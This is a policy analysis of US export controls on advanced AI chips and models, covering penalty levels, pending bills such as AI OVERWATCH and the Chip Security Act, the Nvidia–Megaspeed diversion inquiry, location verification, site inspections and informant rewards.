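David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February that ECRA's financial penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". IANS's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026) reports that he compared the current penalty of about $374,000 per violation with up to $1.2 million under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons. Self made a similar argument for his bill, saying in his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025) that violators should "pay a price that actually hurts".

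The Applied Materials case supports them, since the maximum fine was only about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue. The comparison with weapons is weaker, because the arms law also allows a fine of twice the transaction's value, so the two laws have the same maximum for sales above about $640,000. If ECRA's multiple rose to four, the maximum for an AI server would be double the maximum for a missile part of the same price.

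A fine deters only people who think they might have to pay it. Suppose the dealer makes a $1 million profit on the $10 million server sale and cares only about money. With a $20 million fine, the sale loses money on average if the chance of having to pay is above 5%. With a $40 million fine, that threshold falls to 2.5%. Smuggled chips can sell at a large premium, though, and with a profit of $5 million the thresholds rise to 25% and 12.5%. In this simple calculation, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of getting caught.

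Catching more violators would probably work better than raising fines. A shell company with no assets can't pay a $20 million fine, let alone a $40 million one, and its owners may be out of reach. Research on crime in general has found that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. Higher fines should have the most effect on large, established companies, which are easy to find and can pay.

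Peters's figures are a good argument for spending more on detection. His office had a budget of $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and its cases brought in $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. Together these come to more than three times the budget, although the Cadence settlement presumably accounts for about half of the total. Peters said resources were "spread thin", and the administration had proposed a 123% increase.

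More time to investigate would also raise the chance of punishment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed by Representative Ryan Mackenzie in June, would allow ten years to bring civil and criminal export cases, instead of the current five. For civil cases, issuing a charging letter within the ten years would be enough. The text doesn't restrict the change to later violations, so it could also give more time for recent cases whose five years have not run out. But Congress can't revive a prosecution once the time limit has expired.

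None of this solves the problem of an item without a price. If a transfer is valued at zero, four times its value is also zero, and the fixed maximum of $1.2 million is very little for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A sentence in the law on how BIS should value such transfers would help more than a higher multiple.

### Bills that create new AI offences

Hawley's bill would ban exports of AI technology or intellectual property to China from 180 days after enactment, and it makes no provision for licences. Its export section applies ECRA's criminal and civil penalties. TechInformed (2025) reports fines of up to $100 million for companies. ECRA's criminal fine does not specify that amount, so the figure presumably comes from a separate offence in the bill that concerns research.

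The ban's main defect is that it is too broad. It covers technology that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and its definition of AI includes any automated system that uses computation to "make or aid decisions". A payroll program fits that definition, and the ban might also cover the server that runs it. An American company that knowingly broke the ban by sending either one to its Shanghai office could be committing a crime. The bill also leaves unclear whether publishing open weights counts as exporting them to China. The Commerce Department would have to settle most of these questions in regulations, which it would have 90 days to write.

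The research offence covers people who knowingly work on AI with Chinese universities, companies or laboratories, according to PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. "Knowingly" normally means a person knew the facts, even if they did not know the conduct was illegal. That is a low bar for an offence that could cover an ordinary joint paper. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) call the bill a "sweeping attempt" to cut American AI off from China and warn that it could hurt US technical dominance. The bill had not moved beyond its referral to the Judiciary Committee by June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*.

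Borrowing penalties from another law saves drafting, but the new law may miss later changes to those penalties. The Supreme Court explained in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that when a statute refers to a specific section of another, it normally means that section as it stood when the referring statute was enacted. The civil fines in Hawley's bill might therefore stay at the old level if it became law before the ECRA Penalty Increase Act. Adding "as amended" to the reference would avoid this problem.

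The frontier AI bills of late 2026 mainly regulate the release of a model, as does the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. A release offence would work quite differently from an export offence:

| Conduct | Export offence | Release offence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing open weights without required approval | Usually exempt, because the weights are public | Covered |
| Offering an unapproved model only to Americans | Not covered | Covered |
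| Privately sending weights to a Chinese company after the model has passed its tests | Covered, if the weights need a licence | Probably not covered |

A release offence therefore suits dangers that don't depend on where the user is, such as help building a biological weapon. If the aim is to keep an advantage over a particular country, Congress still needs an export offence. A release offence would also raise the free speech problem from the encryption cases more directly, since it would require permission to publish.

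### Turnover, daily fines, executives and licences

A new law could set the maximum fine as a share of turnover. The EU AI Act, for example, allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, even if it gave the model away. This approach works well for items that have no price, but badly for a smuggler's shell company, which may have no turnover, and it can be excessive for a conglomerate with a tiny AI team.

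Daily fines suit a service that continues after an order to stop. If Anthropic had kept its two models available to foreigners between 12 and 30 June 2026, a fine of $1 million a day would have come to about $18 million. The fine grows each day the company disobeys, but the company can still go to court without risking billions. A daily fine is poorly suited to stolen or leaked weights because copying them may take an afternoon.

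ECRA already allows penalties against individuals as well as companies. A new law could also require a senior executive to certify each year that the company had checked its foreign customers. US securities law requires similar certification of company accounts and punishes executives who knowingly certify false ones. Personal liability would be harder to ignore for executives who might treat a fine as a business cost. It would also encourage them to refuse lawful foreign customers, because they would bear the risk personally while the company kept the revenue.

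Taking away licences is probably the strongest sanction for a company that depends on advanced chips, and BIS can already do this with a denial order. A new law could add milder versions, such as a two-year ban on buying chips above a certain performance level. Such a ban would hurt a data centre operator in Johor without shutting it down, but it would have little effect on a dealer who planned to close the business after one sale.

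### Fair notice, secret letters and excessive fines

The US Constitution requires a criminal law to describe what it forbids clearly enough for people to obey it and for officials to enforce it consistently. Courts apply this requirement less strictly to civil rules for businesses and to crimes that require wilfulness.

The limits for chips meet this standard easily, because a seller can calculate TPP from published figures. Hawley's definition of AI would be much easier to challenge, since almost any software company might fall under it. A limit based on what a model can do is harder to judge, especially if the tests are secret. Congress could deal with this by making developers liable only after officials have told them in writing that the model is covered.

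Congress can let an agency decide what a crime covers, within limits. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the list of controlled substances. The law set criteria, required a published notice and gave each order an expiry date. It barred people from directly challenging a temporary order in court, but the Court noted that a defendant could still challenge the order at trial. A similar power over AI models would have a good chance of being upheld, particularly if the law explicitly let defendants do the same.

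Is-informed letters are harder to defend as a basis for criminal charges because they are not public. A developer that receives one has better notice than any regulation could give, so it could hardly complain of vagueness if it defied the letter. But other parties, such as a cloud provider that hosts the model, may not know about the letter and could still face a civil fine under ECRA's strict liability for helpers.

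In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a man who had tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia. Officials had decided that the scopes needed a licence but had never published the decision, and prosecutors argued that the court had to accept it. The judges refused, and also found too little evidence that the man knew he needed a licence. A new law could avoid this problem by requiring BIS to publish the scope of each letter within, say, 30 days, and by holding helpers liable before publication only if they knew about the letter.

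The Constitution also limits the size of a penalty. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The Supreme Court barred the government from keeping all of it, because the amount was grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence with a maximum fine of $5,000 under the sentencing guidelines. ECRA's maximums are far higher, and courts give weight to Congress's view of how serious an offence is. But under the Penalty Increase Act, serving 10,000 foreign subscribers for a month could carry a maximum penalty of $12 billion for $2 million in sales, if each subscriber counted as one violation. Few people would expect BIS to collect that much, so a cap on the total for one course of conduct would make the law more credible.

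### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in individual chip licences. It would add a new section to ECRA, so anyone who breached that section would face ECRA's ordinary penalties.

The Senate text from April 2026 divides advanced data centre chips into two groups. "Covered" chips include everything in ECCN 3A090, plus chips whose memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit would cover Nvidia's H20, which has about 4,000 gigabytes per second but fell just under the TPP and density limits. BIS could license exports of covered chips to China and other countries of concern, one application at a time.

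BIS would have to refuse every application for the more powerful "restricted" chips. These include any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as the B200, and any chip that first went on the market after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. An H200 from 2024, with a TPP of about 15,800, could still get a licence, while a new chip with a third of its TPP could not. This would stop Nvidia from designing another chip for China just below the upper limit.

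BIS could not change these definitions until two years after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It would then need a majority vote of the interagency committee that reviews export licences, and would have to consult Congress at least 30 days before any change. The wait would give companies stable rules, but two years is a long time in this industry.

BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed conditions and several certifications at least 30 days before approving a licence for covered chips. The notice period is 60 days for submissions between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress usually takes its summer break. Officials would have to certify, among other things, that the buyer will not support a country of concern's military, even indirectly, and that the sale will not adversely affect the US lead in installed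 computing power. Read literally, the second condition is almost impossible to meet, because any large shipment to China narrows that lead. The bill would also cancel existing licences and suspend new ones until two weeks after Congress received the strategy.

The Senate text gives Congress this information but no special power to block a sale. Representative Brian Mast's version for the House defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), adds such a power by barring BIS from issuing the licence if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it within the 30 days. This power would be hard to use, because a joint resolution needs the President's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and the President's own administration would have proposed the licence. The practical effect would come mostly from the delay and from officials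 having to defend each sale to Congress.

### The annual defence bill

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 8 December, negotiators published a combined text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

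Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it contains three chip measures:

- power for Congress over exports of advanced chips, from the AI OVERWATCH Act;
- requirements for businesses to track their chips, to combat smuggling;
- the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

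Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the bill would ban exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, for 18 months. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That resembles the Remote Access Security Act, but requiring the department to control chip rental would not settle whether using a model is an export.

The negotiated version of OVERWATCH seems milder than the April text. According to Banks's summary in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), officials would have to certify that sales of less advanced chips will not reduce US supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. These conditions closely follow the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, and an exporter could realistically meet them. The summary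 does not mention a power to block individual licences. The negotiated version's main effect may be to stop the administration from using regulation to loosen the ban on the most advanced chips during the 18 months.

The measures gained support in November after news of a past relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress he had shared no sensitive information. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) describes a survey in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them.

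The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, has argued that the measures could harm US competitiveness and complicate export policy, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). In the same article, a supporter of the bills said the main obstacle was getting the White House's support.

As of 9 December, the combined text was not yet law. The House could vote on it that week, and it would then need the Senate's approval and the President's signature. Neither Shepardson and Freifeld nor Banks's summary lists the ECRA Penalty Increase Act among the text's chip measures. If the final bill omits that act, it will forbid more exports but keep the fines Congress set in 2018.

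## How do controlled chips still reach forbidden buyers, and what could catch them?

Many diverted AI chips are first sold in what looks like a lawful sale. A company in a permitted country orders the chips, which then go on to a forbidden buyer, or the company turns out to be a front for a Chinese owner. So far, investigators have got little evidence from sellers, inspectors or the chips themselves.

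### Where chips leave the supply chain

Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "there are sources of leakages" along this path, according to the partial transcript in Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). The leaks take several forms:

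- **A false end user.** The buyer tells the seller that the servers are for its own use when they are really for someone else. Singapore has charged four people with fraud by false representation over server purchases, and Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) adds charges against four companies and the seizure or freezing of more than $56 million in assets.
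- **Resale through a third country.** A dealer buys openly, ships the servers to a second dealer abroad and lets that dealer send them to China. Each company knows only its neighbours in the chain.
- **A hidden owner.** The chips stay in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, as the paperwork says, but the company that owns them has a Chinese parent.
- **A purchase inside the United States.** A sale to a Chinese company's American affiliate is not an export. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, gives the example of Aivres, the US affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which is on the Entity List.

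Chips diverted through a false end user or a chain of resales leave their declared location, so an inspector can in principle find them missing. But if the buyer is hiding its real owner, the chips stay where they were declared, and only company records or an employee who comes forward will reveal the violation.

Some of the buyers are organisations the controls are meant to stop. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports purchases by universities that the US government had blacklisted.

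### How many chips?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the researchers worked from reported cases and assumptions about how much smuggling goes unreported. Even the low figure is about 13 times the 758 H100s that a single data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without needing a licence.

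That range is wide because the evidence is uncertain. Press reports overrepresent careless smugglers and may describe one shipment several times as it passes between dealers. Small changes in the assumed share of undetected smuggling also change the total a great deal.

Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that an estimated $1 billion of controlled chips had been sold to China within three months that year, citing the *Financial Times*. If an eight-chip server cost about $500,000 on that market, $1 billion would buy 16,000 chips, or 64,000 a year at the same pace. That is below the think tank's median for 2024 but well inside its range. The two estimates don't really confirm each other, because they cover different periods and the newspaper could count only the trade it could trace.

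Criminal cases give a firmer minimum for the scale of smuggling. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. Most of these are still allegations, and they cover only the schemes that investigators found.

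These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including them would raise the estimate of China's computing power, but it would combine smuggled chips with rentals that were mostly legal until November 2026.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed: what the two governments say

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US and Singaporean officials have both published accounts of their investigations, and these support the following sequence:

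- **2024:** the Commerce Department starts investigating Megaspeed after noticing suspicious activity.
- **February 2025:** Singapore opens its own investigation into Megaspeed and other companies, over possible false declarations about server purchases.
- **May 2025:** Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents visit the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang.
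- **February 2026:** Singapore concludes that it has too little evidence to show that she committed an offence over the declarations.
- **November 2026:** the Justice Department confirms that it is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gives the more detailed account in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It says that companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police were trying to find out whether the servers then went elsewhere. They also found that Alice Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back.

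The two governments had evidently not been working together, and this lack of cooperation helps smugglers who spread a deal over several countries. Singapore learned of the US interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the BIS visit, four months into its own investigation. It then asked the US authorities for help getting information from Supermicro, an American server supplier, and complains that it has received little despite repeated requests.

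Neither government had announced charges against Megaspeed by early December 2026.

### What journalists and politicians allege

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, uses reporting by *The New York Times* to set out the case that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company. In November 2023 its ownership passed from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang to a new Singapore entity, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on sales to companies headquartered in China. Four days later Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers or experience, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on chips.

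Ownership matters as much as smuggling. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, the sales needed a licence even if every chip is still in Malaysia. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) describes corporate records that link the company to past Chinese state investment through a complex network of firms, but a past investment does not establish who controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips.

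Other reports concern the chips themselves. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) says two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips, which need a licence for China, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it cut the company off. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) repeats a separate *New York Times* figure of at least $4.8 billion for equipment bought by a Megaspeed affiliate. Nobody has shown publicly what share of that equipment reached China.

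According to a *New York Times* report relayed by Stanciuc (2026), the US Commerce Department halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in. In their joint statement, issued partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, the two departments say instead that Justice took over the lead after the visit in June 2025. The Commerce agents who lost the case could have seen that handover as a halt, so the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to.

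Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says the reports' assertions are "not supported by verifiable evidence" and that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025 (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026)). It also says it cooperated with US inspections, and has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). The census would be useful evidence if Megaspeed published it with serial numbers, but a company under criminal investigation may well prefer not to.

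### What Nvidia says

Nvidia says it complied with the law and did not know of any diversion. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), its chief executive said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was doing so. He also said he had never given Alice Huang any confidential information.

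Huang's spoken answers were more revealing. When Senator Tim Scott asked whether smuggling was taking place, by Megaspeed or anyone else, Huang said that, regretfully, he believed it was. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to substantiate the claims of diversion. But some equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team look inside some of them. Asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about this, Huang said he did not know.

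The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that Teter told lawmakers the original customer check had raised no "red flags", although Megaspeed had no revenue and unclear ownership at the time. It is hard to believe that a good check would have found none. With $5.7 million, Megaspeed could have bought perhaps twenty servers. A start-up can raise money later, but a new company with no track record that wants billions of dollars of controlled goods is close to a textbook warning sign.

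Poor checking is different from knowing about a violation. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its chief executive (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). McGuire calls the affair a massive compliance failure "at a minimum" and leaves the question of knowledge to investigators.

Senators repeatedly asked how many chips went to Megaspeed, which is the most important number, but did not get an answer. It is also unknown who supplied the company after June 2025, who ultimately controlled it, and whether the chips in Shanghai came from its stock. McGuire suggests Aivres as a possible supplier, because it had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers before. Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed affiliates it had learned about from the press.

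### BIS's inspectors and budget

BIS can visit a buyer before approving a licence, to check that the company and its stated purpose are real, or after delivery, to check that the goods are still there. The visit to Megaspeed was the second kind, a post-shipment verification, which Singapore describes as voluntary. American agents have no power to search a building in another country, so they need the company's agreement and usually the local government's.

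BIS carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in 2023, covering everything under the EAR, including aircraft parts and machine tools as well as chips. BIS has only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2025 one of them was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer's area includes Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, four of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026.

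BIS is also short of money. Its budget was $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, including $87 million for export enforcement, and Congress raised the total to $235 million for 2026. The chips that Bloomberg says Megaspeed imported after June 2025 were worth nine times the 2025 enforcement budget.

More officers would help, but the November rule gives existing officers many more licence applications to verify. BIS relies on companies for most of that checking.

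### Customer checks

Sellers first use software to compare the buyer's name, owners and address with government lists, which takes seconds and costs little. This catches a listed company that uses its own name but misses a new company with no history, which is what a competent smuggler will set up.

A better check is whether the order makes sense. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a buyer of 10,000 chips needs 1,250 servers and about 12.5 megawatts of power, before cooling. The seller can ask for the electricity contract and the building lease, and ask where the money comes from and who will rent the computing power. This takes specialist staff and can delay a sale by weeks, but the cost is small compared with an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

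Megaspeed would have had trouble answering such questions in November 2023. It would have had less trouble a year later, when it had financing, a large Chinese customer and real data centres in Malaysia. A front company can pass every test of substance if its backers spend enough on it. Its ownership is then the only thing wrong, and the seller sees only the ownership papers the buyer chooses to provide.

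Sellers also have a reason not to look too hard, since whoever refuses a suspicious order loses a sale. Strict liability gives them a reason to check, but the threat is weak for a chip designer because the computer maker usually exports the server. Jensen Huang told senators that the end users are "not my customers" and that knowing who they are is a real problem, according to Mollman and Feldman. His point about visibility is fair, but Nvidia decides which computer makers get its scarcest products, and it could make their supply depend on proper checks and on respecting its "no sell" list. If Bloomberg is right about the later imports, that list had little effect on Megaspeed's other suppliers.

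Data centre operators are better placed to watch for misuse after delivery. When the operator is itself the front company, its checks are worthless.

Nvidia has since created two senior posts for compliance and intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. These changes may improve the checks, but they don't change who pays for them or who benefits from a sale.

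### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres:

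maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

The random number stops the chip's owner from preparing an answer in advance. Relaying the signal through other computers doesn't help either, because every detour makes the reply later and the chip look further away. For a landmark in Singapore, the approximate figures are:

| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply | Can it pass a 10-millisecond test? |
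|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 25 km | 0.25 ms | Yes |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | Yes |
| Jakarta | 890 km | 8.9 ms | Barely |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14.3 ms | No |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | No |

Real replies are slower than these minimums because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. A server in Jakarta would often fail the Singapore test and need a nearer landmark. A slow reply therefore leaves the chip's location unconfirmed but does not prove that anyone has moved it, so someone has to follow up.

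Other methods are easier to cheat. A simple relay changes the internet address. A satellite positioning receiver can be fed a false signal, and it also needs an antenna with a view of the sky.

The running cost should be modest. Landmarks are ordinary secure servers, and a few dozen would cover most places with large data centres. Recent Nvidia data centre chips already have a secret key for proving their identity. Most of the expense is for writing secure software, protecting the keys and investigating chips that don't respond.

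A smuggler could defeat the location check by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a device next to the landmark, which would then respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. This takes skill, and must be repeated for every chip if each has its own key. Keeping the chip offline is much simpler. A missing response can trigger an investigation, but banks and military contractors also keep machines offline for good reasons. The check is also too imprecise near a border to easily distinguish Hong Kong from a permitted site a short distance away.

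More fundamentally, a chip's location does not show who owns or uses it. Every chip in Johor could pass a location check while a hidden Chinese owner controlled the data centre, or while Chinese customers rented far more computing power than the November rule allows. Location verification would catch smuggling, but it would push determined buyers towards front companies and remote access.

### The Chip Security Act

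The Chip Security Act would make some form of location verification compulsory. Senator Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties proposed a House version. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before they are exported. The requirement would cover chips and servers in the control list entries for AI hardware and would allow any technique feasible at the time.

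Holders of export licences or other authorisations would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. This duty could have applied to what Nvidia's team saw in Malaysia, though a closed box may not count as "credible information". Many sales to Malaysia also needed no licence in 2025, but the November rule brings more of them within such a duty.

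The text also orders a study of further mechanisms that the department could later require, such as ways to detect what work a chip is doing or to limit the functions of a smuggled one. The defence bill that congressional negotiators published in December 2026 also includes chip-tracking requirements. If it becomes law, its wording will matter more than the original text's.

Nvidia says it has deployed its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. Jensen Huang told senators that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept it. Voluntary tracking is flawed because smugglers will decline it. But honest operators have little to lose by installing it, so sellers could treat a refusal as a warning sign.

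### Industry's objections

*Security.* Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. Supporters of the Act correctly reply that the basic location check, in which a chip signs a number, gives nobody the power to switch the chip off. Reber's objection has more force against the mechanisms in the Act's study, because someone who stole the controls for disabling smuggled chips could use them to disable legitimate ones, such as a hospital's. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring location checks and forbidding remote shutdown in the same law.

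Customers may not want their supplier or the US government to know where their machines are. A distance from a landmark reveals less than the delivery address the seller already has. Software that also reports temperature, workload or network connections reveals much more, since a competitor could use that data to learn when a company is training a large model. A narrow rule would limit collection to the signed reply and its timing.

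One possible cost of location checks is lost sales, since foreign customers who distrust American chips may buy Chinese ones where those are good enough. China has encouraged that distrust, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20. But while the best American chips remain scarce and clearly better, few cloud companies will give them up over a location check. The risk of lost sales will grow if rivals catch up.

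Bot Mutiny also includes an account from Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who has long supported chip tracking, that Nvidia privately told him tracking was feasible. Now that Fleet Intelligence exists, it is harder to claim that the basic technique is impossible.

### Opening the boxes

An inspector who visits a site can check what a signal cannot show, such as whether the site has enough power and whether its staff know who they work for. The inspector can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. If 5% of a data centre's servers are missing, an inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 45%, and the inspector needs to pick around 300 serial numbers to get back to 95%.

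This works only if the inspector has an accurate list of what the site received and can see any machine on it. The second condition easily fails when servers are still in boxes, because a box can be empty. Cotton's letter, summarising *The New York Times*, says of Megaspeed that US officials also found controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Unopened servers may just be waiting for power or cooling, which is common in a new building, but they are also easy to ship onwards.

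An operator who knows an inspection is coming can borrow machines from another site or fill the racks with cheap replicas. Inspectors can detect replicas by having each selected chip sign a random number on the spot, and they can make borrowing harder by visiting linked sites on the same day. They also need to return, because one successful inspection is little evidence that the chips will still be there six months later.

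A team of two or three people might need several days per site, plus travel and preparation, which costs little compared with the hardware. Trained officers and permission to enter are scarcer. BIS could make permission easier to get by making access a licence condition for the five countries it added in November. An operator that refused entry would then risk its next delivery.

### Paying informants

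Employees can know things that outsiders can't, such as who really gives the orders or where a truck went. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate has passed but which is not yet law, would pay them for telling BIS. An informant whose original information leads to a fine under ECRA could receive 10% to 30% of the amount the government collects. For a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million.

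Informants need not be American, which matters because many likely witnesses are warehouse staff, technicians and accountants in Asia. They could report anonymously through a lawyer, though BIS could require a name before paying. People on the Entity List and other blacklists could not claim an award, nor could federal employees acting within their duties. Anyone seeking an award would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury.

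BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. It would then have to update the informant at least every 90 days. An agency with few investigators may struggle to meet these deadlines, especially if large rewards attract many poor tips. The bill would let BIS ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.

Compliance and internal audit staff generally could not claim for what they learned in that role unless they had reported it internally and waited at least 120 days. These conditions would not apply if they had reason to think that the company was obstructing an investigation or that serious financial harm was likely. The wait gives a company the chance to act on its own staff's warnings, but a dishonest company could use those four months to move the chips.

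The reward depends on someone paying a fine. A tip about Nvidia or a large server maker could make an informant rich, but one about a shell company with no assets might earn nothing, even though shell companies do much of the smuggling. The bill also provides for rewarding information that leads to forfeited property, but its award formula covers only fines. Those fines must be under ECRA, so a tip that leads to a conviction for ordinary smuggling might not qualify. Congress could fix both problems by basing the award on everything the government recovers in the case.

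## How do other countries write their controls and penalties?

Most countries that make or trade advanced technology have export controls, and many copy their lists of controlled goods from the same international source. That source has no entry for AI models, and its main limit for computers is poorly suited to AI servers. Each country sets its own penalties, and these vary widely, even within the European Union.

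### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The common source of national control lists is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 countries that has agreed on lists of weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. It is not a treaty, and each member writes the lists into its own law, decides its own licence applications and sets its own penalties. The United States, Britain, Japan and Russia are members, but China, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not.

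The main entry for computers uses a measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientific simulations need that precision, but AI models mostly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In recent years the limit has been 70 trillion weighted operations per second. A server with eight H100s performs about 270 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so it scores about 80 and exceeds the limit even with the lower of the formula's two weights, 0.3. Nvidia's newer B300 is much slower at 64-bit calculations because its design favours AI calculations. A server with eight B300s performs only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so the limit doesn't cover it, although each chip has more than twice the H100's TPP.

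The list also has entries for "neural network integrated circuits" and "neural computers", both written long before today's AI chips existed. The United States later wrote 3A090, evidently because it did not think these entries were enough.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement would find it hard to agree on a threshold for AI models. Every member must approve any change to the control list, and Russia has blocked many proposals since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Members would also have to choose between compute, capability and other tests, a question no country has settled even for itself. Even if they agreed, the new entry would not cover open weights, because the list excludes information in the public domain.

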